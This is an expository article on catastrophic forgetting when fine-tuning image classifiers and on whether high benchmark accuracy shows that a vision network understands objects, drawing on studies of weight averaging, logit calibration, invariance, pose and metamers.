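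Suppose a network has only two weights. It multiplies an ear response by the first and a coat response by the second, then adds the products. A positive score means "dog" and a negative one means "wolf". Earlier training set the weights to 0 and 2, so a wolf with responses of 1 and −0.5 correctly scores −1. A new breed of dog with responses of 1 and 0 scores 0, and the developer retrains the network on this dog alone until the dog scores 2.

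| Weights | Score of the dog | Score of the wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining: 0 and 2 | 0 | −1 |
| After retraining on the dog: 2 and 2 | 2 | 1 |
| After retraining on both: 2 and 6 | 2 | −1 |

The dog's coat response is 0, so gradient descent changes only the ear weight. The wolf has the same ear response as the dog, so its score also rises by 2, and the network now classifies it as a dog. The last row shows that two weights are enough to classify both animals correctly. Gradient descent did not reach that solution because the wolf was not in the new training set, so its score had no effect on the loss.

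In general, a training step on photo x changes the score of another photo x′ in proportion to x · x′, the sum of the products of their corresponding features. An animal with an ear response of 0 would have kept its old score. The neural tangent kernel measures the same kind of overlap between images for a whole network.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. They trained a small network on sums that involve a one, then on sums that involve a two, and it abruptly forgot the first set. Roger Ratcliff soon found the same effect in networks of several sizes and types. According to Robert French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, these two papers are generally credited with bringing the problem to researchers' attention.

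### How a random output layer distorts features

Fine-tuning on new classes usually starts with a new output layer that has random weights. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, show how this can spoil good features in the layers below. They analyse a network with two linear layers,

f(x) = vᵀBx

where B is the pretrained layer and v is the new output layer. With squared error, gradient descent changes B only along directions that occur in the new training images. For any direction u at right angles to all of them, the features Bu stay exactly as they were.

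Suppose two numbers describe each image, (1, 0) for photographs and (0, 1) for sketches. The pretrained layer multiplies the first number by b₁ and the second by b₂, then adds the results. Both b₁ and b₂ start at 1, and the output weight v starts at 0. The correct answer is 2 for both kinds of image, but fine-tuning uses only photographs.

| Method | b₁ | b₂ | v | Answer for a photograph | Answer for a sketch |
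|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.60 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The linear probe can change only v, so it has to raise v to 2, which also gives the right answer for sketches. Fine-tuning raises v and b₁ together. For very small steps, v² − b₁² stays at its initial value of −1, so the error on photographs reaches zero when v is 1.25 and b₁ is 1.60. No stopping point gives the right answer for both photographs and sketches, because sketches require v to be 2, and b₁ would then be 2.24 and the answer for photographs 4.47.

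Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the pretrained features are good and the random output layer starts far from the ideal one, the error on unfamiliar directions stays above a fixed level throughout fine-tuning. To avoid this, they first train the output layer with the rest of the network frozen, then fine-tune everything. In the example, the error on photographs is already zero when the second stage begins, so the features don't change.

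The example also shows that a network can fail on sketches without losing the feature it needs for them. The weight b₂ is still 1, and an output weight of 2 would still give the right answer for sketches, but no single output weight now gives the right answer for both kinds of image.

The researchers then fine-tuned real networks on six tasks and tested them on ten collections of images that differed from the training images. In one task, for example, the training photos of bears showed black and sloth bears, while the test photos showed brown and polar bears. The table gives the average accuracies in percent.

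| Method | Images like the training images | Changed images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Output layer first, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The linear probe beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten changed collections. The other two closely imitate the original images, so distorted features did little harm there. Fine-tuning also won when the researchers started from a network with worse features, as the theory predicts. When they used the changed images to choose the best time to stop fine-tuning, its average accuracy rose only to 61.3%.

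Measurements of the features support the theory less clearly. On the task with the bears, fine-tuning moved the representations of familiar images by an average of 0.0188 and those of changed images by 0.0167. The theory predicts that the representations of familiar images will move more, but those of changed images moved almost as much. The effect of the random output layer is clearer, because training that layer first made both movements almost twenty times smaller.

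### Averaging the old and new weights

A random output layer can't be the only cause, because fine-tuning also harms networks that start with a good one. CLIP, which learned from images with captions, can classify a photo by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled training photos for the task. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, used CLIP's representations of such phrases as the initial output layer and fine-tuned the network on ImageNet. They then averaged the network's weights before and after fine-tuning:

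θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Here θ₀ stands for the old weights, θ₁ for the new ones and α for the share given to the new ones. The table shows the accuracies in percent, and the average uses α = 0.5.

| Network | ImageNet | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | Sketches | Difficult photos | Average of five changed collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
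| Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Averaged weights | 86.8 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 79.9 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning raised the score on ImageNet by almost 10 points and lowered it by about 5 on the changed collections. The averaged network did better than both others on every measure in the table. The two-weight network shows how this is possible. With α = 0.25, its weights are 0.5 and 2. The dog then scores 0.5 and the wolf −0.5, so the network classifies both correctly.

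Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random weights normally gives a network no better than an untrained one. But fine-tuning starts from the old weights, and accuracy seems to stay high all along the straight line between the old weights and the new ones. When only the output layer has changed, averaging the two networks' weights is the same as averaging their logits. Wortsman and colleagues found that the original classifier was more confident on most of the changed images and the fine-tuned one was more confident on ImageNet, so the average tended to follow whichever classifier was more accurate. They leave open why averaging works so well when all the layers have changed.

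Accuracy on the new task barely reflected the damage. Two fine-tuning runs whose learning rates differed by a factor of ten scored within 0.3 points of each other on ImageNet, but differed by up to 8 points on the changed images.

Averaging has limits in larger systems. In *Model-Dowser*, Hwang, Nguyen and Kim (2026) fine-tuned multimodal language models, which answer in text about images, on ImageNet-R and several other tasks. Methods that merge the old and new weights quickly stopped helping once fine-tuning reached the earlier layers of the language part. The researchers suggest that the larger changes disrupt the representations too much for merging to repair.

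### What a narrow dataset costs

Fine-tuning on a narrower set of classes than ImageNet's can do far more harm. Xia (2026) found this in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* by fine-tuning a small version of CLIP on each of four collections separately, with fewer than 2,000 images each time, then testing zero-shot classification on other collections. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained. The last column is for LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of them.

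| Fine-tuned on | Everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-100) | Food | Renditions (ImageNet-R) | CIFAR-100, with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 41.2 | 83.6 | 73.7 | 86.4 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 21.8 | 39.7 | 29.4 | 97.7 |
| Textures | 21.4 | 33.8 | 38.4 | 85.0 |
| Traffic signs | 7.0 | 8.8 | 19.7 | 67.2 |

Six epochs of training on traffic signs cut CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 61.3% to about 4%, where random guessing would get 1%. On textures, full fine-tuning was barely more accurate than LoRA (71.8% compared with 71.2%), but LoRA kept four times as much of the CIFAR-100 accuracy. The trade-off was larger on traffic signs, where full fine-tuning reached 94.6% and LoRA only 80.8%.

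Larger training steps caused more forgetting. After training on satellite images, the network kept 55.0% of its CIFAR-100 accuracy at the lowest learning rate and 3.7% at the highest. Where the weights changed also mattered. Training only the last block at a high learning rate changed the weights more than one of the full fine-tuning runs did, yet it preserved 83.8% of the CIFAR-100 accuracy, compared with 22.3% for the full run. Changes to early layers pass through every later layer, which may be why they do more harm. Averaging the old and new weights equally, as Wortsman and colleagues did, raised the share of CIFAR-100 accuracy kept from 43.9% to 90.8%, and the network still classified 94.5% of the satellite images correctly.

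Xia's study covers one family of networks and short training runs, so the exact percentages may not hold for other networks or longer runs. But the general problem is well established. Mukhoti (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, reported it for most methods of full fine-tuning across ten tasks and called it concept forgetting. Mukhoti's remedy adds a penalty to the loss when the representations move away from the original network's, which steers gradient descent toward preserving old behaviour.

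Fine-tuning on more varied material seems to do less harm. In *CLIP-FMoE* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning of a larger CLIP model on captioned images lowered its average zero-shot accuracy by nearly 4%. The networks and tests differ from Xia's, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Multimodal language models can also lose much of their earlier ability. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills*, trained one such model, LLaVA-OneVision, on five tasks in turn, including bird classification, counting and reading clocks. Its average score on eight other benchmarks fell from 76.4 to 49.0. When they trained only the attention layers of the language part, which exchange information between words and image patches, the average fell by 0.6 points. The model still improved by 24.9 points on the new tasks, compared with 29.9 before.

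### When the knowledge is still there

Fine-tuning can lower CLIP's zero-shot accuracy without overwriting what the network knew. The zero-shot test compares an image's representation with fixed representations of phrases, so it can fail if fine-tuning shifts the image representations, even when those of dogs and teapots are still far apart. Xia didn't train new linear probes for the old classes, so the results can't distinguish such a shift from a loss of knowledge. The success of weight averaging can't distinguish them either, because the average includes the original weights, which could supply the missing knowledge.

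Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, tested the possibilities separately. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet on renditions or sketches from half of the classes in a collection, then tested it on all the classes in the new style. The table gives average accuracies in percent.

| Network | Classes used in fine-tuning | Absent classes |
|---|---|---|
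| Before fine-tuning | 23.5 | 23.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 81.3 | 3.5 |
| After adding a constant to the absent classes' logits | 73.6 | 47.6 |

Adding the same number to the logits of all the classes absent from the new training set made the fine-tuned network twice as accurate on them as it was before fine-tuning, even though it had seemed to forget them. Suppose a sketch of a fox has logits of 6 for "fox", 4 for "wolf" and 3 for "dog", and of these three classes only "dog" is in the new training set. The absent classes are never the right answer during fine-tuning, so gradient descent keeps lowering their logits. If the logits become 2, 0 and 5, the network answers "dog". Adding 4 to the logits of the two absent classes raises them to 6 and 4, which restores "fox" as the answer because its logit is still 2 higher than that of "wolf".

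Fine-tuning even improved the features. When Mai and colleagues ignored the output layer and assigned each image to the class with the nearest average representation, accuracy on the absent classes rose from 32.5% before fine-tuning to 50.5% after. Learning how sketches of some objects differ from photographs evidently helped the network recognize sketches of others.

The researchers used test images to choose the constant in the table, so 47.6% is optimistic. A constant estimated from the fine-tuning images alone still raised accuracy on the absent classes from 3.5% to 30.5% and lowered accuracy on the other classes by only one point. The result also depends on the training method. It was robust with plain gradient descent, but Adam and similar methods, which adjust the step size for each weight, degraded the network when the settings were poor. Xia used such a method, so some of the losses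 in that study may be real damage to the features.

Zhu and colleagues also found that some forgetting reverses. After training on counting, their network described ordinary photos with sentences such as "There are 2 photos in the photo". It still recognised the objects but had become too likely to produce numbers, and its scores on other benchmarks fell as this tendency grew. Training on a different specialised task then restored part of the lost performance, even though that task did not include the old benchmarks.

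Experiments on language models show that access to old knowledge can disappear and return quickly. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of new training. A recovery test restored it to nearly 100% when run at that point, and to 96% when run at the end of the new training. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues trained language models on invented biographies, then only on biographies of new people. Recall of some old facts collapsed, partly returned as this training continued, and then slowly declined.

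Palit and colleagues trace the collapse to a shift that moves the representations of all the old facts in the same direction, towards the answers common in the new data. Subtracting this shift eliminated the collapse in a model trained on synthetic data. The slow decline comes from smaller changes, specific to each fact, that build up and don't reverse. The shared shift resembles the bias that Mai and colleagues corrected with one constant, but nobody has shown that the same sequence occurs in image classifiers.

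Even methods designed to remove classes may only hide them. *An Illusion of Unlearning* (2026) examined methods that reduce a network's accuracy on chosen classes to zero. With many of these methods, images of the "forgotten" classes still formed clusters, and assigning each image to the nearest class average identified its class accurately.

### When the features themselves are lost

*Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) separates the two kinds of loss by measuring accuracy on each old task in two ways. Shallow forgetting is the fall in the network's own accuracy. Deep forgetting is the fall in the accuracy of a new linear probe, and only this second fall is evidence of overwriting. If the network's accuracy drops from 90% to 20% but the probe's drops only from 92% to 88%, most of the knowledge is still linearly readable.

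In one study, pretrained image classifiers showed negligible deep forgetting when trained on a series of tasks. Networks that started from random weights lost more of their features, but mixing a few old photos into the new training largely prevented this. Protecting the output layer took many more old photos. The benefit of broad earlier training has been known since the early 1990s, when Phil Hetherington found that first training a network on many similar items reduced interference, according to *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*. Hetherington measured how much the network retained by "savings", the reduction in training needed to relearn the old material.

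Pretraining doesn't always protect the features. In another experiment by Mai and colleagues, a pretrained ResNet-50 correctly classified 73.7% of images from absent classes when each image was matched to the nearest class average. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 75.8%, but fine-tuning with the output layer frozen lowered it to 69.5%. The researchers suggest that when a network can't lower the absent classes' logits through its output layer, it has to change its features instead.

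Features can also fade long after the network has learned the new task. Lanzillotta and colleagues prove that, late in training, the new classes stop changing the part of the representation that they don't use. This part can still hold information about the old classes, but weight decay multiplies its average for each old class by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0005, 61% of that average remains after 100,000 steps and 0.7% after a million. A short fine-tuning run would therefore erase little this way.

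## What high accuracy shows about understanding the objects

A fine-tuned network can score well on its new task after losing the ability to recognise food or drawings, so a score on one set of test photos measures little of what the network can do. Yet people often take a high score to mean that a network understands what a dog is. "Understanding" has no agreed definition, but it implies several abilities that researchers can test.

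| Ability | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Registering an object's parts and shape | A dog's muzzle is nearer to the camera than its tail | Train probes to read depth and the direction of surfaces |
| Recognising the object in unusual poses and places | A dog lying on its back in a boat is still a dog | Show 3D models from random angles |
| Separating changes that matter from changes that don't | A new collar leaves a dog a dog, but a cat's head and body would not | Change a picture while keeping the network's response the same |
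| Relating the object to other kinds | A dog has more in common with a fish than with a brown rug | Ask for the odd one out of three pictures |

Test photos usually come from the same sources as the training photos, so accuracy on them measures none of these abilities separately. If 95 of the 100 dogs in a test set stand side-on to the camera, a network that recognises dogs only from the side can score 95%. If every dog in the set has a dog's ears, muzzle and tail, a network that checks only the ears can score as well as one that checks all three. Mistaking a whippet for a greyhound counts as one error, and so does mistaking it for a teapot, so the score doesn't measure how the network relates one kind to another. Madry (2020), in *Why Do Our Models Learn?*, describes large vision benchmarks as proxies for the real tasks people care about.

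### Different pictures with identical scores

A picture of a cat can get exactly the same scores from an image classifier as a picture of a dog, so the scores don't reflect everything that makes an animal a dog. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a classifier that let them calculate such pictures directly.

Their network is related to the i-RevNet, but it is reversible all the way to the class scores, while the i-RevNet is reversible only up to its last convolutional layer. It turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image contains, and can turn any such list back into an image. A thousand of these numbers are the scores, or logits, which alone determine the answer. The researchers call the rest nuisance variables, and an image of 150,528 numbers would have 149,528 of them. The network's error on ImageNet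 was 29.5%, between those of VGG-19 (28.7%) and ResNet-18 (30.4%).

To make a test picture, Jacobsen and colleagues ran two photos through the network. They kept the logits z_s of one photo, took the nuisance variables z_n of the other, and ran the network backwards on the combination:

x = F⁻¹(z_s, z_n)

The new picture looks like the second photo, but the classifier gives it exactly the same scores as the first photo for all 1,000 classes. The researchers could combine the visible content of almost any image with any set of scores.

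Suppose three numbers describe an animal's ears, muzzle and tail, with 1 for a dog's version and −1 for a cat's. A dog is (1, 1, 1) and a cat is (−1, −1, −1). A network uses the ear number as its "dog" score and passes the other two on unchanged. Combining the dog's score with the cat's other numbers gives (1, −1, −1), a cat with a dog's ears, and the network gives this animal the same "dog" score as a real dog. A real image has many thousands of other numbers, so the part that comes from the dog can be too small to notice.

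The combined pictures aren't ordinary photographs. Some have coloured blotches, and the pictures would be typical of real photos only if the logits and the nuisance variables varied independently. The experiment shows that the logits determine very little of what a person sees in a picture, but it doesn't show that photos of cats often get a dog's logits. The researchers got the same result with an ordinary ResNet-152, so it isn't limited to reversible networks. For that network, they had to search by adjusting each picture over 3,000 steps of gradient descent until its logits nearly matched those of another image.

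An artificial task shows why a test set can miss such a weakness. The classifier must decide whether a point with 100 coordinates lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 10. A classifier that measures the point's distance from the centre but ignores the last coordinate will make almost no mistakes. A typical point on the small sphere has a last coordinate of about 0.1, and leaving it out only changes the measured distance from 1 to 0.995. But raising that coordinate to 9.95 moves the point to the large sphere, while the classifier still measures 0.995 and places it on the small one. Jacobsen and colleagues confirmed that a classifier with this flaw can reach perfect accuracy, since random test points almost never have most of their length in one coordinate.

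The reversible network retained the missing information but did not use it to classify images. On handwritten digits, a new classifier trained only on the network's unused outputs, called nuisance variables, had an error of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% of the network's own logits.

### The diagnosis and a proposed loss

Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy. Because the network is reversible, the information about the label Y in an image X splits exactly into two parts:

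I(Y;X) = I(Y;Z_s) + I(Y;Z_n | Z_s)

I(Y;Z_s) is the information the logits carry about the class, and the other term is the information the nuisance variables add once the logits are known. Training with cross-entropy increases the information in the logits. In the example with three numbers, the ears already supply the full 1 bit that separates dogs from cats, so the muzzle and tail add nothing and the loss doesn't reward including them in the score. If a later image has misleading ears, the classifier can't use the muzzle to correct its answer, because the score doesn't depend on the muzzle.

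The researchers' remedy, independence cross-entropy, adds a second classifier that tries to predict the label from the nuisance variables alone:

L = −log p_s(y) + log p_n(y)

Here p_s(y) is the probability that the logits assign to the correct class, and p_n(y) is the probability that the second classifier assigns to it. The second classifier is trained to raise p_n(y), while the main network is trained to lower it. The second classifier's term is −0.01 if it assigns the correct digit a probability of 99%, and −2.30 if it can only guess among ten digits. The main network can therefore lower its loss by moving all information about the digit out of the nuisance variables and into the logits. Another term in the full version makes training more stable and encourages the two sets of variables to be independent.

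Jacobsen and colleagues prove that the logits will then hold all the information about the label that a set of altered images contains, under these assumptions:

- Training has removed all information about the label from the nuisance variables.
- The alteration doesn't make the nuisance variables more informative about the label.
- The logits and nuisance variables don't reveal more about the label in combination than the logits do alone.

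The guarantee does not ensure correct answers. If an alteration swapped the logits of dogs and cats, the logits would still contain the full 1 bit of information, but every answer would be wrong. Training can also meet the first assumption only to the extent that the second classifier can find the remaining clues.

In a practical test, the researchers added a clue to each training digit, either a single bright pixel whose position revealed the digit or a background texture that matched it. The test images had no such pixel in the first case and random textures in the second. The table gives the errors in percent.

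| Network and loss | Pixel removed | Textures random |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8 | 87.8 |
| Reversible network, cross-entropy | 57.1 | 73.7 |
| Reversible network, new loss | 34.7 | 60.0 |

All three networks had made almost no errors on the training images. The two reversible networks differ only in their loss, and the new loss lowered the error by 22 and 14 percentage points. The remaining error was still large, given that the same design misclassifies only 0.4% of ordinary digits. With the new loss, exchanging nuisance variables on ordinary digits changed a digit's style but not its identity. Jacobsen and colleagues tested the loss only on digits, so it is unproven for photographs.

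Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore tiny changes designed to alter its answer, but it can also make the network more likely to ignore changes that alter what an image shows. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) showed that such changes can be small. Suppose a classifier turns every pixel below 0.5 black before classifying a digit. It will ignore faint noise, but also a faint stroke of brightness 0.4 that turns a 1 into a 4. The researchers altered digits by amounts that robust networks are meant to tolerate and showed them to 40 people. Changing about 26 pixels per image altered the digit that people saw in 55% of cases, and changing every pixel by up to 0.3 did so in 21%. When people saw a new digit, the robust networks' answers matched theirs less than 58% of the time for the first method and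 less than 5% for the second. Networks without adversarial training were less vulnerable.

### Familiar objects at unfamiliar angles

Recognising an object also requires ignoring some large changes, such as a rotation. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested this with detailed 3D models of 30 objects from ImageNet classes, including a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light. From common viewpoints, Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, classified 83.2% of the images correctly, above its 77.5% on ImageNet itself. The researchers then placed each object at random angles and positions within the camera's view. For the median object, the network classified 3.09% of these images correctly.

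Both sets of images had the same plain background, so a lack of context can't explain the gap. The random poses also varied the distance, and most of the correct answers came from objects close to the camera, so rotation isn't the only cause. A person might also struggle with some of the most distant objects. But rotating an object by 8 to 10 degrees from a pose that the network classified correctly was typically enough to produce an error. AlexNet and ResNet-50 also failed on more than 99% of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified.

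When Alcorn and colleagues added images of the 30 objects in strange poses to AlexNet's training set, its error on new random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The network had learned how one particular bus looks upside down, but little that carried over to another bus. The researchers acknowledge that more varied 3D models might have produced a more general ability. Their results fit the kind of loss in which a network never learns a feature, since photographs of overturned buses are rare.

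The networks in this study are old, but Galella and colleagues found similar weaknesses in their MAPS experiments of 2026.

### Images that only one network recognises

Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical to a person because they stimulate the receptors in the eye equally. Researchers call such pairs metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They adjusted random noise by gradient descent until one layer responded to it almost exactly as it did to a real photo. All later layers then respond to both images in nearly the same way, so the network gives them the same label.

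About twenty people in each experiment sorted the images into 16 categories. They recognised metamers made from early layers, which look much like the original photos. With metamers from the last layers, which often look like noise, their accuracy was little higher than the 6% expected from guessing. The result was the same for all ten standard image networks in the main tests, including five trained on datasets larger than the ImageNet benchmark.

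The method reveals more than the experiment with swapped logits because it compares whole layers, not only the scores. If two images have the same representation at a late layer, even a new classifier trained on that layer can't tell them apart. However, the match is never perfect, and a classifier could still use the tiny remaining difference.

Four self-supervised networks, trained without class labels, also produced metamers from their late layers that people couldn't recognise, so class labels are not the main cause. Training networks on images with altered textures, which makes them rely more on shape, didn't make the metamers easier to recognise. Adversarial training made them much easier to recognise, though still harder than natural photos, while training with random changes of the same size did not. This is consistent with the experiments on digits, because adversarial training can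 remove some harmful invariances far from any real photo while adding others close to it.

Other networks also failed to recognise most metamers generated from the late layers of standard networks. If the task required a network to ignore the differences between a metamer and the original image, other networks trained on the same task should ignore them too. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network.

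People might also have private invariances, but nobody can check by making metamers for a person, because the method needs full access to the system's responses. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and architecture greatly reduced private invariances in networks, so a recognition system doesn't need to have them. That is a fair argument about recognition systems in general, but it doesn't establish how many private invariances people have. Passing the test would also prove little, since a network that merely copied its input would pass perfectly, with the original photos as its only metamers.

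Later networks with adversarial training still categorize images differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 17 of the top-ranked robust ImageNet classifiers on 1,008 images made with the help of four other models. All 17 agreed with people less than the 86% to 88% that people's own consistency would allow. The more robust classifiers agreed with people no more than the rest did.

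### Depth and shape

Classifiers do better on tests of what they encode about an object's shape. In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) froze a range of networks and trained probes to estimate the depth (distance to the camera) and the direction the surface faces at every pixel. The table gives the percentage of pixels for which the estimated depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, or the estimated direction was within 30 degrees of the true direction.

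| Network | Training signal | Depth, rooms | Depth, objects | Direction, rooms | Direction, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT III | Class labels | 86.9 | 59.7 | 74.1 | 68.7 |
| ConvNeXt | Class labels | 80.2 | 43.6 | 59.2 | 64.8 |
| CLIP | Captions | 52.1 | 25.0 | 63.1 | 56.1 |
| DINO | Images alone | 80.4 | 56.6 | 77.0 | 76.2 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone, larger collection | 93.4 | 68.8 | 85.3 | 81.9 |

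DeiT III, a vision transformer trained only to assign labels from the larger version of ImageNet, encoded depth far better than CLIP did. On indoor scenes it beat MiDaS, which was trained to estimate depth and scored 78.7%. So a network can learn a good deal about the shape of a scene from labels that don't describe it. The self-supervised DINOv2 did better than DeiT III, but it was trained on many more images.

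The scores only indirectly measure what the penultimate layer holds, because the probes were nonlinear and combined three layers, and the comparison did not include an untrained network. A probe can also learn that pixels near the bottom of a photo usually show a nearby floor. Much of CLIP's score may come from such guesses, so the differences between networks are more informative than the scores.

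El Banani and colleagues also tested whether a network represents the same point in a similar way from different viewpoints. They took pairs of photos of a room and matched each patch in one to the patch in the other with the most similar representation. For the best of the four layers they tested in DeiT III, halfway through the network, 38% of the matches were correct when the viewpoints differed by less than 15 degrees, and 7% when they differed by more than 60. The figures were 21% and 5% for DeiT III's last layer, and 47% and 8% for DINOv2's middle layer. Photos from very different angles are harder for any system to match, but the researchers also found that an image generator, Stable Diffusion, matched one leg of a chair with another leg, so its representations captured the kind of part but not which one it was.

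Newer methods have overcome much of this difficulty. *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) reports that its method, which is designed for several views of a scene, has low matching errors even at extreme angles. Plain classifiers process one image at a time, so they can't draw on other views.

### Do more accurate networks see more as people do?

For years, networks that classified photos better also resembled human and monkey vision more closely. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report that this trend has reversed. They compared networks with recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, the area where an object's position and size are easiest to read from the cells' activity. The best fit improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the best-fitting networks explained roughly half of the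 variation in the cells' responses. Among more accurate networks, the best fit declined.

Linsley and colleagues found the same reversal when they compared a second set of recordings with hundreds of networks from a public library. Of these networks, 111 were as accurate as people on a relabelled version of ImageNet and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02, fitted the recordings no better than a small network from 2019. Kisel and colleagues' results suggest that part of EVA-02's lead comes from fitting ImageNet's wrong labels.

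Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of photos that help to identify an object, and compared these with the pixels each network's decision was most sensitive to. A network with adversarial training matched people most closely. More accurate networks relied increasingly on other things, such as backgrounds and watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to classify photos and match people's markings at the same time, the networks also fit the monkey recordings better, so the divergence isn't inevitable. A poor match also isn't proof of poor understanding, since a network could recognise a dog reliably by a method that no animal uses.

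How a network relates one kind of object to another is closer to what people mean by understanding than its accuracy is. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) asked people to pick the odd one out among three pictures. When two pictures came from one class and the third from another, label-trained classifiers did very well. One, a large vision transformer, matched the majority choice 93.7% of the time, compared with 89.2% for individual people. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, a smaller transformer trained on labels matched people's choices only 36.1% of the time, compared with 61.9% for people and 33.3% for guessing. On fine distinctions within a category, the smaller transformer scored 46.0% and people 65.9%.

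The classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, which share their colours, textures or backgrounds. This is to be expected when the labels make every class equally different from every other. It also fits Mehta and Bonner's finding that training on eight very broad classes can bring a network closer to people's judgments than training on 1,000.

Fine-tuning can repair much of this. Muttenthaler and colleagues applied a linear transformation to a large pretrained network so that it predicted human choices well. They then used it to label many sets of three ImageNet pictures and fine-tuned other networks on those labels. The smaller transformer's score on the broad comparisons rose to 65.7%. With one labelled example per class, the fine-tuned networks did better in 32 of 40 combinations of network and image collection. Because the large network needed only a linear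 transformation, it probably already represented the broad relations but weighted them too lightly.

General-purpose models have improved on some of these measures. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model for text and images, roughly matched or slightly beat the better vision networks on the odd-one-out test, but scored well below the fine-tuned ones. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested 45 models on how they group the elements of a picture. Thirty-four were more accurate than people, but only four of these, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, shared people's mistakes about as consistently as people share one another's. A model can therefore be highly accurate and make human-like errors, but neither guarantees the other.

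It is hard to say what causes the differences. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) points out that most comparisons involve networks that differ in architecture and training data as well as in what they were trained to do.

### What a high score is evidence of

There is a good argument that accuracy is evidence of understanding. A network can't separate 120 breeds of dog by luck, so it has to compute something about build, coat and head shape, and these features should be useful for more than naming breeds. Several results support this. Networks trained to classify also encode depth and position, and their fit to the monkey recordings improved along with accuracy for years. Madry reports that more accurate networks use more information from backgrounds but make fewer errors when the backgrounds are misleading.

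A rise in accuracy from 40% to 70% is better evidence of broad knowledge than a rise from 85% to 90%. Above about 70%, higher accuracy no longer goes with a better fit to the recordings. Kornblith and colleagues also found networks whose accuracy on ImageNet was within a point of each other but whose accuracy at telling cars apart differed by more than 20 points.

Others hold that accuracy shows competence at the labels and nothing more. Alcorn and colleagues write that the networks classify images well but are still far from true object recognition. This view is largely right about a network's answers, as the overturned buses and the pictures with swapped logits show, but it is too strong as a claim about everything inside the network. Digits could be identified from the reversible network's nuisance variables as accurately as from its logits, and DeiT III encoded depth even though its labels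 did not include it. The view also overstates the role of labels, since self-supervised networks fail the metamer test too.

### When ignoring detail is abstraction

A third position is that discarding detail is not a failure. Having the concept "dog" means treating a white dog on a sofa and a black dog on a beach as the same kind of thing, and people ignore such differences too. *When more precision is worse* (2026), by Müller and Klausing, argues that a classifier's representations should leave out irrelevant features, because a network that relies on them fails when they change. People don't always apply this standard to AI systems. In the study, 59 participants rated a simulated system that decided whether people near a railway were in danger. They saw other images that the system supposedly treated as similar. Participants gave higher ratings when these images matched in the person's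 distance from the tracks, but most were indifferent to whether the system had also retained the irrelevant background.

Some evidence also suggests that late layers, where classifiers compress most, can be the most human-like. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that the final layer matched people's behaviour best in every convolutional network tested, but not in all vision transformers.

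A classifier that ignores a change in a picture may be abstracting or making a mistake, depending on what the change does to the object. Jacobsen and colleagues distinguish the two by comparing the classifier with an oracle, such as a person who names what the picture shows. A change is a nuisance if the person's answer stays the same, and semantic if it doesn't. The classifier's answer can change or stay the same in either case, so there are four possible outcomes.

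| | Person's answer stays the same | Person's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Network's answer stays the same | Useful invariance, such as ignoring where a dog stands | Harmful invariance, such as giving a picture of a cat a dog's scores |
| Network's answer changes | Harmful sensitivity, such as misclassifying an overturned bus | A correct response to a different object |

Abstraction justifies only useful invariance. It explains why a classifier may reasonably lose a dog's position or coat colour, but not why it gives the same scores to pictures of different objects. It doesn't fit the metamers well either, because other networks trained on the same task don't ignore the same differences. Classifiers also make both kinds of error in the table, ignoring some changes that matter and reacting to others they should ignore, so "discards too much" is an incomplete description.

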